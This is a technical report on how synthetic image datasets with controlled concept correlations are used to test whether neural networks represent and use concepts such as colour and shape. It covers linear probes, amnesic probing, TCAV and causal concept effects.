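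Hermann and Lampinen set the correlation with a conditional probability. They pair each shape with a colour at random, for example triangles with red and trapezoids with orange. At a probability of 0.5, half the triangles are red, and the rest are equally likely to have any of the other colours. With ten colours, 0.1 means no correlation and 1 means that every shape has its paired colour. At every setting below 1, the data contain blue triangles and red trapezoids, so a tester can vary either property while keeping the other fixed. Repeating the experiment at several settings shows how strong the correlation must be before the network's behaviour changes.

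Researchers can also make a concept more common in one class than in another. In BARS, a dataset by Goyal and colleagues, each image contains one red or green bar. The class is the bar's orientation, horizontal or vertical. The table shows four settings and how well a bar's colour predicts its orientation in each, assuming classes of equal size.

| Red among horizontal bars | Red among vertical bars | Red bars that are horizontal | Green bars that are vertical |
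|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 40% | 60% | 60% |
| 98% | 2% | 98% | 98% |
| 99% | 1% | 99% | 99% |
| 99% | 50% | 66% | 98% |

In the last setting, green almost determines the class, while red is only a weak hint. This lets a tester check whether a network relies on a colour that is informative in only one direction. Goyal and colleagues used similar proportions for an object pasted onto pictures of bathrooms and showers.

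Colour can also vary continuously. In Colored-MNIST, a set of coloured handwritten digits, each digit has its own average colour, and the program draws the colour of each image from a normal distribution around that average. Goyal and colleagues varied the spread $\sigma$ of this distribution from 0.02 to 0.05. As the spread grows, the colours of different digits overlap more, and colour becomes a less reliable guide to the digit. Continuous colour lets researchers study gradual changes in a concept, but they have to measure the correlation in the finished images, because its strength depends on how far apart the average colours are as well as on $\sigma$.

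A one-way rule, such as "only triangles may be red", allows both red and blue triangles but excludes red squares. A tester can therefore measure whether colour affects a network's answer for triangles, but not how red affects its answer for other shapes. Suppose a network reports a triangle whenever an object is triangular or red. It answers correctly on all the permitted images, and changing a triangle from red to blue does not affect its answer. A tester with only those images would conclude that the network ignores colour, even though it would call a red square a triangle.

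### When two concepts always occur together

Perfect co-occurrence allows even fewer comparisons. Scimeca and colleagues built training sets with perfect co-occurrence to find out which of several equally informative properties a network tends to rely on. $X_{ij}$ denotes an image with colour $i$ and shape $j$, where each index runs from 1 to $L$. The training set contains only images with $i=j$, and the correct label is that shared number. This is called a diagonal set because its images lie on the diagonal of a table with colours as rows and shapes as columns.

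One network might answer with the number of the colour, $f(X_{ij})=i$, and another with the number of the shape, $f(X_{ij})=j$. Both answer every diagonal image correctly, so they can't be distinguished using the training images or any number of new diagonal images. They give different answers only off the diagonal, for example to an image with colour 1 and shape 2. This is a cue-conflict image, because its colour and shape correspond to different answers, whereas in training they always corresponded to the same one.

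Scimeca and colleagues measure the preference on all $L^2$ combinations, weighted equally:

$$\mathrm{acc}_{\text{colour}}(f)=\frac{1}{L^2}\sum_{i,j}\Pr[f(X_{ij})=i].$$

The score for shape is the same, with $j$ in place of $i$ inside the brackets. A network that always follows colour scores 1 for colour but only $1/L$ for shape, because the two properties give the same answer only on the diagonal. With three colours and three shapes, its answer matches the shape in three of nine cases. No network can score 1 for both. When Scimeca and colleagues trained networks on a diagonal version of dSprites, the networks followed colour far more than the other properties, although those were just as informative.

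Cue-conflict images show which property determines the network's answer, but they combine properties in ways that were absent from the training set. Adding a few of these images to the training set would fix this, but the properties would then no longer be perfectly correlated. Hesse and colleagues faced a related problem with images of birds that lack a part. They included such birds in training and counted every class that fitted the remaining parts as correct, so the network had already trained on images like those used to test it.

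### Holding back images that break the correlation

The dataset cFMNIST, from *Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026), contains images of clothing with an added cue, such as a coloured patch, that matches the item's class with probability 0.5, 0.8 or 0.95. It has two test sets of 5,000 images each. The first keeps the training set's probability, to measure how well the network does on familiar data. Because this set contains few exceptions, the second assigns the cue at random. At 0.95, the cue should not match the class in about 250 images of the first set and 4,500 of the second.

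Researchers can also leave some combinations of concepts out of the training images entirely. *A Comprehensive Survey on Visual Question Answering Datasets and Algorithms* (2024) describes a version of CLEVR in which cubes are grey, blue, brown or yellow, and cylinders are red, green, purple or cyan. In a second version, the two shapes swap colours. Spheres can be any of the eight colours in both versions. A model trained on the first version and tested on the second has therefore seen every shape and every colour, but not the new combinations for cubes and cylinders.

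The most precise test images are counterfactual pairs, two images that are identical except for one concept. In *Unit Testing for Concepts in Neural Networks*, Lovering and Pavlick (2022) generated such pairs using 18 classes, each a combination of layout, shape and type of outline. They sampled 1,000 sets of background values, such as the positions and sizes of the shapes, and rendered each set in all 18 combinations. If the network's answer differs between the two images in a pair, the cause must be the concept that changed or something that necessarily changes with it.

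The probe set also needs images that break the correlation. For the concept red, Nicolson and colleagues use images in which all four objects are red, with shapes and textures that occur in the dataset. If only triangles can be red in the dataset, every object in these images is a red triangle. Hermann and Lampinen avoid this problem by training their probes on images in which the properties are uncorrelated, even when those properties were correlated in the network's training images.

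### Checking the finished data

A rule about which combinations are permitted does not determine how often each one occurs. Suppose only triangles may be red in Elements. If the program chooses among all 27 permitted kinds of object with equal probability, one object in nine is red, and the correlation coefficient between red and triangle is 0.50. If it chooses a colour first and then a permitted shape, one object in three is red and the coefficient is 0.71.

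The two methods also differ in how many images should contain a striped triangle. With four independently drawn objects, the share is about 38 percent under the first method and 52 percent under the second. Nicolson and colleagues report striped triangles in 2,374 of 5,000 test images, or 47 percent, which matches neither method. The program must therefore choose objects in some other way, and we can find the actual correlation only by counting the finished images.

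The researcher should measure the correlation across both objects and images, because the network receives whole images. When only triangles may be red, all red objects are triangles, compared with 25 percent of other objects, a difference of 75 percentage points. But an image without a red object still contains four objects, each with a 25 percent chance of being a triangle, so about 68 percent of such images contain at least one. Every image with a red object contains a triangle, so the difference between the two groups of images is only 32 points.

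Counting properties can't reveal cues that nobody recorded. To look for them, one can withhold the information a model should need and test whether it still does better than chance. CLEVR comes with questions about its images, and Johnson and colleagues tested a model that read the questions without seeing the images. Its accuracy was about 50 percent for size (two options), 12.5 percent for colour (eight), 50 percent for material (two) and 33.3 percent for shape (three). Guessing would give the same rates, so the wording of these questions did not reveal the answers.

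### Common construction errors

A common error is to give identical images different labels. A square looks the same after a quarter turn, but dSprites labels the two orientations differently. A network can only guess between them, so its accuracy stops rising for squares while it keeps improving for less symmetrical shapes. Scimeca and colleagues merged the labels of orientations that look the same.

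Objects can also hide one another, so the label may include something the image does not show. The resulting errors would be concentrated in crowded images. CLEVR's program prevents objects from being completely hidden by rejecting overlapping objects, keeping their centres apart and requiring every object to be at least partly visible.

A network may detect a difference that people can hardly see. Lovering and Pavlick asked 150 people to sort their images into the 18 classes, and the majority answer matched the intended label only 63 percent of the time. People often confused clean and fuzzy outlines. By comparison, a human expert classified 97.4 percent of the FunnyBirds test images correctly. Data with a low human score can still be used, but the concept's name may not describe what people see.

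A concept can also be misnamed because some property never varies across the images. In *Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models* (2026), one synthetic dataset contrasted striped and solid shapes, but the words "striped" and "solid" were not significantly important. The top-ranked words were "bars" and "cube", because every shape was a rectangle. Varying the shapes would have separated texture from shape.

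Sometimes the added concept helps so little that the network never learns it. Goyal and colleagues found that networks ignored a pasted object when the two kinds of scene were easy to tell apart, so the object's measured effect was zero. They therefore chose bathrooms and showers, the two scenes easiest to confuse.

The opposite error is to include an unintended cue. Scimeca and colleagues also built diagonal sets from photographs of faces, in which age, gender and ethnicity all predicted the label. Networks classified new diagonal images perfectly, but none of the three properties fully explained their accuracy. This suggests that the photographs contained another cue that nobody had labelled.

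Random sampling can create correlations too. FunnyBirds has nine tails and six wings, which make 54 pairs, but it has only 50 classes. If the classes are a random sample of the 2,592 possible birds, about 21 of the 54 pairs should be missing, so some tails predict which wings a bird can have. Counting how often each pair of parts occurs would reveal this before training.

A researcher can also misjudge which setting means "no correlation". In Trifeature, 0.1 is the chance of a match among all ten colours, but each training set contains only seven of them. Among seven equally common colours, a match occurs by chance with probability 1/7 (about 0.14), so a setting of 0.1 would make matching pairs slightly rarer than chance.

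## Testing whether the network represents the concept

When a program controls which concepts occur together, a researcher can train a network on one set of images and examine its activations on another. To test whether the network represents a concept, the researcher uses a linear probe with several controls. Hermann and Lampinen worked out most of these controls in experiments on shape, texture and colour.

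### The procedure

Suppose a network has learned to classify shapes, and the question is whether it also represents colour.

1. Freeze the trained network so that its weights no longer change.
2. Choose a layer and record its activations on images in which colour, shape and texture are uncorrelated, even if they were correlated in the network's own training images.
3. Train a linear probe to predict colour from the activations. Hermann and Lampinen used multinomial logistic regression, which computes one weighted sum per colour and converts the sums into probabilities.
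4. Test the probe on images with shapes and textures that it has not met before.
5. Compare its accuracy with chance, and with the accuracy of a probe on an untrained copy of the network, whose weights still have their random starting values.

| Control | What it rules out |
|---|---|
| Frozen network | Training the probe taught the network the concept |
| Uncorrelated concepts | The probe detects red by detecting triangles |
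| Held-out values of other concepts | The probe has memorised combinations such as "red square" |
| Chance level | The probe is guessing |
| Untrained network | The concept was readable before the network learned anything |

Held-out images are essential because a linear probe can fit almost any labelling of its training set, including a random one, when the layer produces more numbers per image than there are training images. The last convolutional layer of AlexNet, one of the networks in the experiments, produces 9,216 numbers per image, but a Trifeature training set contains only 3,430 images.

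The Trifeature training set leaves out three of the ten values of each concept (shape, texture and colour). The set sizes are consistent with ten images per combination. The remaining seven shapes, seven textures and seven colours make 343 combinations, which gives 3,430 training images. For a colour task, the validation images combine the seven training colours with the 51 pairs of shape and texture that include at least one held-out value, which gives 357 combinations and 3,570 images.

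Comparing the trained network with an untrained one tests whether training produced the representation, which the other controls do not test. If colour is just as readable before training, the trained network still represents colour, but not as a result of training.

### Before and after training

Besides Trifeature, Hermann and Lampinen used Navon images, which show a large letter made of small copies of another letter, such as an H made of Ts. The large letter counts as the shape and the small one as the texture. Each of the 26 large letters is paired with each of the 25 other letters in five positions, which gives 3,250 images.

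The researchers trained two standard image classifiers, AlexNet and ResNet-50, to report one concept while the others varied independently of the label. They probed AlexNet's last convolutional layer and the two fully connected layers after it, and ResNet-50's activations before and after the final step that averages over positions in the image.

Probes could read colour, shape and texture from untrained networks. On Trifeature, they read colour perfectly from AlexNet's last convolutional layer and from ResNet-50. They were less accurate on shape and least accurate on texture, but well above the chance level of 1 in 7 on both. On Navon images, probes read both shape and texture from the untrained AlexNet's last convolutional layer with over 60 percent accuracy, where chance is 4.3 percent. Accuracy fell in the later layers.

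Training raised the accuracy for the concept the network was trained on, unless that accuracy was already perfect. It usually lowered the accuracy for the other concepts, though not to chance. A network trained on shape therefore still represented colour, which was useless for its task. Training on shape had made colour harder to read, but a researcher who did not compare the trained network with the untrained one might conclude that training had taught it about colour.

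The accuracies are probably a little too high, because Hermann and Lampinen tried 36 combinations of settings for each probe and kept the one with the best validation accuracy. They did the same for untrained networks, so the comparison between trained and untrained networks is more reliable than the individual figures. For Trifeature, they also narrowed AlexNet's fully connected layers to 29 units each and did not settle how this affected the results. Wider layers might have kept more information about the irrelevant concepts.

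### When two concepts predict the label

In the next experiment, two concepts each predicted the label perfectly, so the network could use either or both. The concepts were uncorrelated in the probe images, so the probes could still measure each one separately.

When two concepts both predicted the label, one was always much easier to read from the network than the other. With shape and colour, probes read colour almost perfectly from AlexNet and shape considerably less well. With shape and texture, shape was easier to read. The order was the same in ResNet-50 and in the untrained networks. Hermann and Lampinen did not pair colour with texture. The less readable concept sometimes became harder to read than it was before training, even though it predicted every label. This happened to shape in both networks when it was paired with colour.

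Hermann and Lampinen then let one concept predict the label perfectly and varied how often a second concept matched it. After training, the second concept was usually about as easy to decode with probes as in the untrained network, or harder, although they had expected it to become easier as the correlation rose. The strength of the correlation made little difference until it was very high, and the second concept became slightly easier to decode than before training only at a matching probability of 0.9. Correlation in the training images therefore doesn't reliably indicate how well a network represents the accompanying concept.

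### A reliable concept against an easy one

To test whether a network would rely on an easy feature even when a harder one predicted the label better, Hermann and Lampinen replaced the images with strings of 32 zeros and ones. The first 16 digits contained the easy feature, which a single weighted sum can extract. The other 16 contained a hard feature that no weighted sum can extract, the exclusive or (XOR) of two digits, which is 1 when exactly one of them is 1. The hard feature matched the label 90 percent of the time, and they varied how often the easy one did, from 50 to 100 percent.

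They trained small five-layer networks on 256 examples and directly measured how much the networks used each feature, with test data in which only one feature still predicted the label. When the easy feature was unreliable, the networks used the hard one. But they switched to the easy feature before it became as reliable as the hard one, and already relied on it more when it was only 80 percent reliable.

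Probes could read the easy feature fairly well even when it was useless, but they could read the hard feature reliably only when the network was using it. To check whether the hard feature was still present in another form, Hermann and Lampinen trained non-linear probes with a hidden layer of 64 units on 2,048 examples. These did little better than linear probes. Probes recovered individual input digits more easily, with about 80 percent accuracy even for digits in the half of the input that did not matter. The networks had kept some of the information needed to compute the hard feature, but had not computed the feature itself.

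The order in which the networks learned the features may explain this. In networks where the easy feature was right 65 percent of the time, probes could read it with about 75 percent accuracy before training, but could read the hard feature only at chance. The networks learned the easy feature first, then partly replaced it as they learned the hard one. The small training set may have made the hard feature especially difficult to learn, so networks might switch at a different point with more data.

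### Learned equally well, represented unequally

In these experiments, the network usually did not need the concepts it represented weakly, which could explain why their representations were weak. In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) ruled out this explanation by training networks to report each concept through a separate output. The concepts were statistically independent, and in most experiments the networks reported all of them with over 95 percent accuracy on new data.

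Probe accuracy cannot distinguish strong from weak representation once it reaches 100 percent, so they used another measure. A probe predicts the concept from the activations. They instead predicted the activations from the concept, and calculated how much of the variation this explained:

$$R_f^2 = 1-\frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert \hat\phi_f(x)-\phi(x)\rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert\phi(x)\rVert^2}.$$

Here $\phi(x)$ is the activation vector for input $x$ minus the average over all inputs, and $\hat\phi_f(x)$ is the best linear prediction of $\phi(x)$ from the value of concept $f$ alone.

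The share of variance a concept explains can differ from how accurately a probe predicts it. For example, let the activation be $3e\,u + h\,w$, where $e$ and $h$ are independent and equally often $+1$ or $-1$, and $u$ and $w$ are perpendicular directions of length one. The concept $e$ explains $9/10$ of the variance and $h$ explains $1/10$, but a linear probe can predict either one perfectly.

The first experiment again used 32 binary inputs. The easy feature was the value of one input, and the hard feature was whether the sum of four others was odd. The networks learned both perfectly. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a later discussion of the same results, reports that the easy feature explained over 50 percent of the variance in the layer just before the output, and the hard one about 5 percent. The easy feature's share kept growing long after the networks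 had learned it, and grew fastest while they were learning the hard one.

Learning order explains part of the gap, which shrank but did not disappear when Lampinen and colleagues trained a network on the hard feature first. The rest seems to arise because networks can compute a hard feature in many ways. One network can compute XOR with a unit for "at least one input is 1" and another unit for "both are 1". A second network can have one unit for each of the two input pairs that make XOR true. Both networks are correct, but inputs that are close together in one are far apart in the other, and the distances between the four possible inputs have a correlation of about −0.8 across the two networks.

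A large network may contain parts of several such solutions, and the value of the hard feature alone doesn't capture their variance. Lampinen and colleagues therefore also measured the variance explained by every pattern of the relevant inputs, and the gap disappeared for networks that had learned the hard feature first. A feature present in 10 percent of the examples also explained less variance than an equally difficult one present in 50 percent, although the networks' outputs were perfectly accurate for both.

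In the later work on images, the earlier ranking of colour over shape over texture did not always hold. Convolutional networks without residual connections (shortcuts that carry activations past some layers) represented colour most strongly. ResNets, which have these connections, represented shape most strongly, even though colour was still the easiest concept for them to learn. When the images had three objects and each concept had only two possible labels, both kinds of network represented colour and texture more strongly than shape. A researcher therefore can't assume a fixed ranking for a new network. The two studies also measured different things, since the earlier one tested which concept a probe could read when either was enough for the task.

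Lampinen and colleagues tested whether these representations affected the output of one of the small networks. For each feature, they subtracted the average activation pattern without the feature from the average pattern with it, then added multiples of the difference to the activations. Moving along the easy feature's direction flipped the network's output for the easy feature on every test input and never changed its output for the hard one. Moving along the hard feature's direction did the reverse, except when the step was extremely large. Flipping the output for the hard feature took a much smaller step, as in the example above, where reversing $h$ takes a step of 2 and reversing $e$ takes a step of 6. A concept that accounts for little of the variance can therefore still have a full effect on the output.

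This is a problem for methods that look for the largest sources of variation. Principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which activations vary most, showed two clusters for the easy feature and almost no trace of the hard one. Comparisons between networks can mislead in the same way. Lampinen and colleagues found that a network trained on both features looked very similar to one trained on the easy feature alone. They also use "representation" in a stricter sense, close to Baker and colleagues' third level, by which a shape classifier would represent colour only if colour affected its answers.

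### Concept vectors in Elements

In the Elements dataset, the classes require every concept, so training does not favour suppressing any of them. Nicolson and colleagues' probes tended to become more accurate in later layers, whereas probe accuracy for irrelevant concepts in AlexNet fell. Colours were easy to read at every layer they tested. Shapes and textures were harder to read in one early layer, and they left that layer out of their analysis.

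They also compared the directions that the probes found. For each pair of concepts, they calculated the cosine similarity between their CAVs and averaged it over all pairs of vectors trained with different random negative images. They did the same for each concept with itself, which gives the appropriate baseline for the other values because it shows how similar two vectors for one concept are when only the negative images change.

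| Training images | Similarity of the red and triangle vectors |
|---|---|
| All combinations equally likely | No positive association |
| Only triangles may be red | Small positive association |
| Red and triangle always together | Close to the similarity of each concept with itself |

The probe images in these comparisons followed the same rule as the training images, so either set could have caused the similarity. These comparisons therefore lack one of the procedure's controls.

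Colours had negative similarities with each other. Nicolson and colleagues conclude that the vector for red also means "not blue" and "not green", and that training favours opposed directions for concepts that exclude each other. A short calculation suggests that the probe images could produce the same pattern alone. Suppose the network gives each of $k$ equally common colours its own direction, all perpendicular and equally long. The positive images for red contain only red objects, while the random images contain all the colours. The difference between the two averages points towards red and away from every other colour. Two such vectors have a cosine similarity of

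$$-\frac{1}{k-1},$$

which is −0.5 for the three colours of the simple dataset and −0.2 for the six of the standard one. Nicolson and colleagues did find weaker negative similarities in the standard dataset, and they too suspected that the number of concepts in each group was the reason. For mutually exclusive concepts, then, the value to expect from a network with no special arrangement is $-1/(k-1)$ rather than zero.

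Cosine similarity compares two vectors, but it does not measure how images score along a vector. To measure this, Nicolson and colleagues took the dot product of one concept's vector with the activations of images of another concept. If the red vector is entangled with the triangle concept, triangle images should score higher along it than random images do.

When the concepts were uncorrelated in the training images, images of the other concept scored about the same as random ones. In both correlated versions, the red and triangle images scored higher than the random images along either vector. Nicolson and colleagues take this as evidence of entanglement, although their formal definition requires the distributions to be completely separate, which is a stronger condition than the shift they found.

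The test images can also cause such a shift. If only triangles may be red and all nine permitted pairs of colour and shape are equally common, a third of triangles are red, compared with a ninth of all objects. Triangle images would therefore score higher even along a vector that responded only to red. A cleaner check would compare blue triangles with blue squares, since neither contains red.

### Two warnings from text

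A probe can succeed even when the task never required the concept. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) showed this in *Probing the Probing Paradigm* with networks that decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. They made tense useless for this task by keeping only pairs in which both main verbs were in the past tense. They built similar sets in which every subject, or every object, was singular. For comparison, they trained the same networks on equally large samples in which the property varied.

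They then trained nonlinear probes, with a hidden layer of 200 units, to read the property from the networks' sentence vectors. The probes' training and test sentences shared none of the words that revealed the property, so the probes could not pass the test by memorising verbs or nouns. Holding back shapes and textures in a test for colour serves the same purpose.

The table gives the probes' accuracy for a network that averages its activations over all the words in a sentence. Chance is 50 percent. The last two columns are for networks that learned their word vectors from scratch instead of starting with vectors from a much larger body of text.

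| Property | Varied in training | Constant in training | Varied, from scratch | Constant, from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tense | 82.9% | 82.8% | 63.8% | 63.1% |
| Number of the subject | 79.5% | 78.8% | 68.5% | 69.1% |
| Number of the object | 76.1% | 75.5% | 63.9% | 63.8% |

Making the property useless for the task barely changed the probe's accuracy. Removing the pretrained word vectors lowered it considerably, which means much of the information came from earlier training on another task. A researcher whose network starts from pretrained weights should therefore probe the pretrained version as well as one with random weights.

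Training puts little pressure on a network to discard a constant property, which might explain why it survived. But Ravichander and colleagues also tested a property that varied at random. The task was to decide whether two strings of the letters a and b began with the same letter, and the researchers inserted a c into a random half of the strings. Probes detected the c well above chance, even though it was irrelevant to the task. Probe accuracy was lower for networks with smaller sentence vectors, which supports the suspicion that AlexNet's narrowed layers affected how much irrelevant information it kept.

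Kumar and colleagues describe the opposite case, in which a probe succeeds even though the network does not seem to represent the concept. They fine-tuned a language model, RoBERTa, to detect contradictions between sentences. None of the training examples contained negation words such as "no" or "never", so the classifier had no reason to rely on them. They then trained probes to detect negation, and varied how often the labels for negation and contradiction matched in the probes' data.

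Probe accuracy was a sensible measure when the concept and the task label were uncorrelated in the probe data. It was about 50 percent, which is chance, when the concept was absent from the activations, and about 94.5 percent in synthetic sentences where the concept was present. Correlation raised accuracy in both cases. If the activations contain only the task label, a probe can predict the concept by copying that label, and it will be right whenever the two agree. If they agree in 80 percent of examples, the probe can reach 80 percent accuracy for a concept that is absent.

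Ravichander and colleagues could still detect tense in a network when it stayed constant in training, but Kumar and colleagues detected negation only at chance in uncorrelated data. These results seem to conflict, but the networks, tasks and properties were different. Kumar and colleagues also used linear probes, and a stronger probe might have detected negation. The fact that a concept never varied in training is therefore not enough to conclude that a network lacks it.

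Where the probe data are already correlated, the examples that break the correlation reveal the problem. A probe that copies the task label is right on every example where label and concept agree, and wrong on every example where they differ. Kumar and colleagues turn this into a spuriousness score,

$$\psi = \left|1-\frac{\text{accuracy on the exceptions}}{\text{accuracy of a clean classifier on the exceptions}}\right|,$$

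where the exceptions are the examples that break the correlation and a clean classifier is one trained on data in which the other label is constant. If the probe gets 45 percent of the exceptions right and a clean one gets 90 percent, the score is 0.5. They apply the same score to the network's own classifier, to estimate how much it relies on the concept.

### Removing what a probe has found

Some researchers also use the probe to delete the concept, a method called amnesic probing. If the network's accuracy then drops, they conclude that it was using the concept. The false alarm that Kumar and colleagues found in synthetic sentences also occurred with real text. On the contradiction task, a classifier had no reason to use negation, but its accuracy fell to chance after repeated removal at every level of correlation above zero. On two sets of tweets, where the classifiers had no reason to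 use the author's gender or race, accuracy fell below 60 percent.

Stopping the removal early does not solve the problem. Kumar and colleagues used sentence length as the concept in their synthetic sentences, so they could change it directly and measure how the predictions changed. At an agreement of 0.8, by the time the classifier's accuracy began to drop, changing the length shifted its predicted probability by about 25 percentage points, more than before the removal began. The probe's direction was a mixture of length and the task's own feature, so projecting it out mixed length into what remained.

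Another method trains the network and a probe against each other, so that the network learns activations from which the probe cannot predict the concept. On the contradiction task, this reduced but did not eliminate the classifier's reliance on negation. On the tweets, it made no significant difference. On the synthetic sentences, a classifier trained with this method relied on length, although an ordinary classifier did not rely on it at all.

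Kumar and colleagues explain the failure with a classifier that predicts a person's profession from two numbers, one for profession and one for gender. The method compresses these into a single number. If that number keeps only profession, the gender probe scores 50 percent, which is chance. The probe can also score 50 percent when the number mixes in some gender, and the classifier then still uses gender. The mixture can separate the professions by a wider margin, so training may favour it.

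### What a positive and a negative result license

If a linear probe beats chance on uncorrelated images with held-out values of the other concepts, a researcher can conclude that the network represents the concept at that layer, in a form that a weighted sum can recover. If the probe is also more accurate than one trained on the untrained network, training made the concept easier to decode. Neither result shows that the network uses the concept, since probes could decode the random letter c and the tense of a verb when the task needed neither. The test also rules out only the alternative concepts that the researcher balanced. If every red object in the probe images were slightly brighter than the others, the probe might be detecting brightness instead of redness.

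A negative result means that this kind of probe, with this much data, could not read the concept at this layer. Ravichander and colleagues suggest that a negative result can be more meaningful than a positive one, and the experiment with the easy and hard features supports this, because the hard feature became unreadable where the networks stopped using it. But the gender probe at 50 percent is a counterexample. Lampinen and colleagues discuss a more extreme counterexample, homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer calculate with encrypted data without decrypting it. An observer without the key could read nothing useful from the intermediate values, although the whole calculation depends on them.

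If no linear probe on the last layer before the output can detect red better than chance on balanced images, then red does not change the average logit of any class. Each logit is a weighted sum of that layer's activations, so it is itself a linear probe. If a logit differed on average between red images and others, some threshold on it would detect red better than chance.

Even then, the network may use red. Suppose the class is "red triangle or blue square", and the images contain equal numbers of red and blue triangles and squares. Changing the colour of any object changes the correct answer, so an accurate network must use colour. But half the red objects and half the blue ones belong to the class, so the answer alone doesn't reveal the colour. If the last layer keeps only the answer, no probe there can read the colour, and the researcher would have to look in an earlier layer.

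## Testing whether the network uses the concept

A researcher can test whether a network uses colour by changing the colour in an image and checking whether the output changes. This works even for the class "red triangle or blue square": repainting an object changes the answer, although a probe on the last layer may be unable to read colour. One version of the test is to redraw each image with a single concept switched and average the change in output. Another is to show the network cue-conflict images, in which two concepts point to different answers, and count how often its answers follow each concept.

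### Switching one concept

The first version has four steps.

1. Choose a concept and the two values to compare, such as red and blue.
2. Draw each test image twice from the same settings, once with each value, so that shapes, positions and textures stay the same.
3. Run both images through the network and subtract the output for blue from the output for red.
4. Average the differences over all pairs.

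Goyal and colleagues call this average the causal concept effect (CaCE). Their definition splits the making of an image into two stages. A process $h$ first sets the values of all the concepts, and any correlation between them arises here. A process $g$ then draws the image $I$ from those values:

$$(C_0,\dots,C_k)=h(\epsilon_C),\qquad I=g(C_0,\dots,C_k,\epsilon_I),$$

where $\epsilon_C$ and $\epsilon_I$ are independent random noise. The do-operator, written $do(C_0=a)$, comes from Judea Pearl's theory of causation. It overwrites concept $C_0$ with the value $a$ after the first stage and leaves the other concepts as they were. For a classifier $f$, the effect is

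$$\mathrm{CaCE}(C_0,f)=\mathbb{E}_g[f(I)\mid do(C_0=1)]-\mathbb{E}_g[f(I)\mid do(C_0=0)].$$

Without the do-operator, the formula becomes the difference between two conditional averages, one over images that happen to be red and the other over images that are not. These two groups may also differ in shape.

In an example made up for this report, only triangles may be red, and the nine permitted pairs of colour and shape are equally common. One network outputs "triangle" when the object is triangular, and another when the object is triangular or red. Both classify every permitted image correctly.

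| The network reports a triangle if the object is | Average for red minus average for blue | Effect of repainting from blue to red |
|---|---|---|
| Triangular | 1 − 1/4 = 3/4 | 1/3 − 1/3 = 0 |
| Triangular or red | 1 − 1/4 = 3/4 | 1 − 1/3 = 2/3 |

A third of all objects are triangles, and repainting doesn't change that share, so the first network's average stays at 1/3. The second network outputs "triangle" for every object painted red. The conditional averages can't distinguish the networks because those averages are computed only from images on which the two networks agree.

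A network can use a concept even if the average effect of changing it is zero, because changes in opposite directions cancel out. For the class "red triangle or blue square", painting a blue triangle red raises the score and painting a blue square red lowers it. If the two shapes are equally common, the average can be zero, so the researcher should also report the effect for each shape. Changing a concept may also barely move a probability that is already close to 0 or 1, which is a reason to repeat the calculation with logits.

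For a concept with $N$ values, Goyal and colleagues compare one base value with the average over the others. Their printed formula divides the sum of the $N-1$ other terms by $N$, which would give a non-zero effect for a network with a constant non-zero output. Dividing by $N-1$ avoids this.

### Known effects in bars, digits and scenes

Goyal and colleagues first applied the test to BARS, their dataset of red and green bars classified by orientation. They trained a small network on each of four versions and measured colour's true effect by flipping the colour of every test bar. The outputs are probabilities, so the largest possible effect is 1.

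| Red among horizontal bars | Red among vertical bars | True effect of colour | Difference of conditional averages | TCAV score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 40% | 0.00 | 0.21 | 0.76 |
| 98% | 2% | 0.47 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| 99% | 1% | 0.58 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 99% | 50% | 0.39 | 0.69 | 0.96 |

The conditional differences mostly reflect the data. With classes of equal size, a network that always classified the orientation correctly and ignored colour would have differences of 0.20, 0.96, 0.98 and 0.64. The measured values are close to these, even though the true effects range from 0 to 0.58.

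The TCAV scores are not on the same scale as the effects. Random directions often average close to 0.5, which Schnoor and colleagues treat as neutral, so a score of 0.76 is about 0.26 above neutral. Because the score does not measure the size of each effect, a concept can score 1.00 whether its effect is 0.58 or 0.01. The clearest discrepancy is in the first row, where colour has no measurable effect but the TCAV score is well above 0.5. Even there, tiny effects with a consistent sign could raise the score while the true effect rounds to 0.00.

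In a separate comparison, 90 percent of horizontal bars and 10 percent of vertical bars were red. With enough training data, the network ignored colour, but the TCAV score was still 1.0. For balanced bars, Goyal and colleagues report a TCAV score of zero, which they interpret as no importance. On the usual scale, zero would mean that a step towards the colour never raises the logit, so they may be using a different convention.

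Colored-MNIST has ten classes of coloured digits, so the effect is the average absolute change in the ten class probabilities. Its maximum is 0.2, since a complete switch from one digit to another changes two of the ten probabilities by 1. As the spread of colours around each digit's average widened from 0.02 to 0.05, the true effect fell from 0.094, almost half the maximum, to 0.058, and the conditional difference fell from 0.154 to 0.118. ResNet-100, a deep network, relied on colour more than a simple convolutional network did.

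The third dataset has an object pasted onto pictures of bathrooms and showers. The network trained on it used the object even at 60/40, with an effect of 0.13, whereas the network trained on BARS ignored colour at the same proportions. Bathrooms and showers are easy to confuse, which may have made a weak cue more useful.

### When nobody can redraw the image

Photographs don't come from a drawing program, so Goyal and colleagues trained a generative network, a conditional variational autoencoder, to stand in for one. Its encoder compresses an image into a short code, and its decoder draws an image from a code, a class label and a concept value. The first of their two estimates uses only the decoder, which draws two images from the same random code with different concept values. The second encodes a real image, decodes it with the concept flipped, and compares the output of the network being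 tested for the original and the copy.

They tested these estimates on the pasted objects and on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, where the classifier predicts gender and the concept is blonde hair. The true effect isn't available for faces, so they approximated it using StarGAN, an image-editing network that can change hair colour realistically.

| Concept share in the two classes | True effect, or StarGAN for faces | Decoder only | Encoder and decoder | Difference of conditional averages | TCAV score |
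|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scenes, 60% and 40% | 0.13 | 0.15 | 0.08 | 0.23 | 0.72 |
| Scenes, 95% and 5% | 0.60 | 0.54 | 0.26 | 0.79 | 0.99 |
| Scenes, 99% and 1% | 0.69 | 0.65 | 0.35 | 0.84 | 1.00 |
| Scenes, 99% and 50% | 0.33 | 0.31 | 0.29 | 0.49 | 0.94 |
| Faces, 60% and 40% | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.76 |
| Faces, 95% and 5% | 0.47 | 0.48 | 0.47 | 0.64 | 0.98 |
| Faces, 98% and 2% | 0.45 | 0.54 | 0.44 | 0.71 | 1.00 |
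| Faces, 99% and 1% | 0.52 | 0.59 | 0.51 | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| Faces, 99% and 50% | 0.18 | 0.21 | 0.17 | 0.38 | 0.95 |

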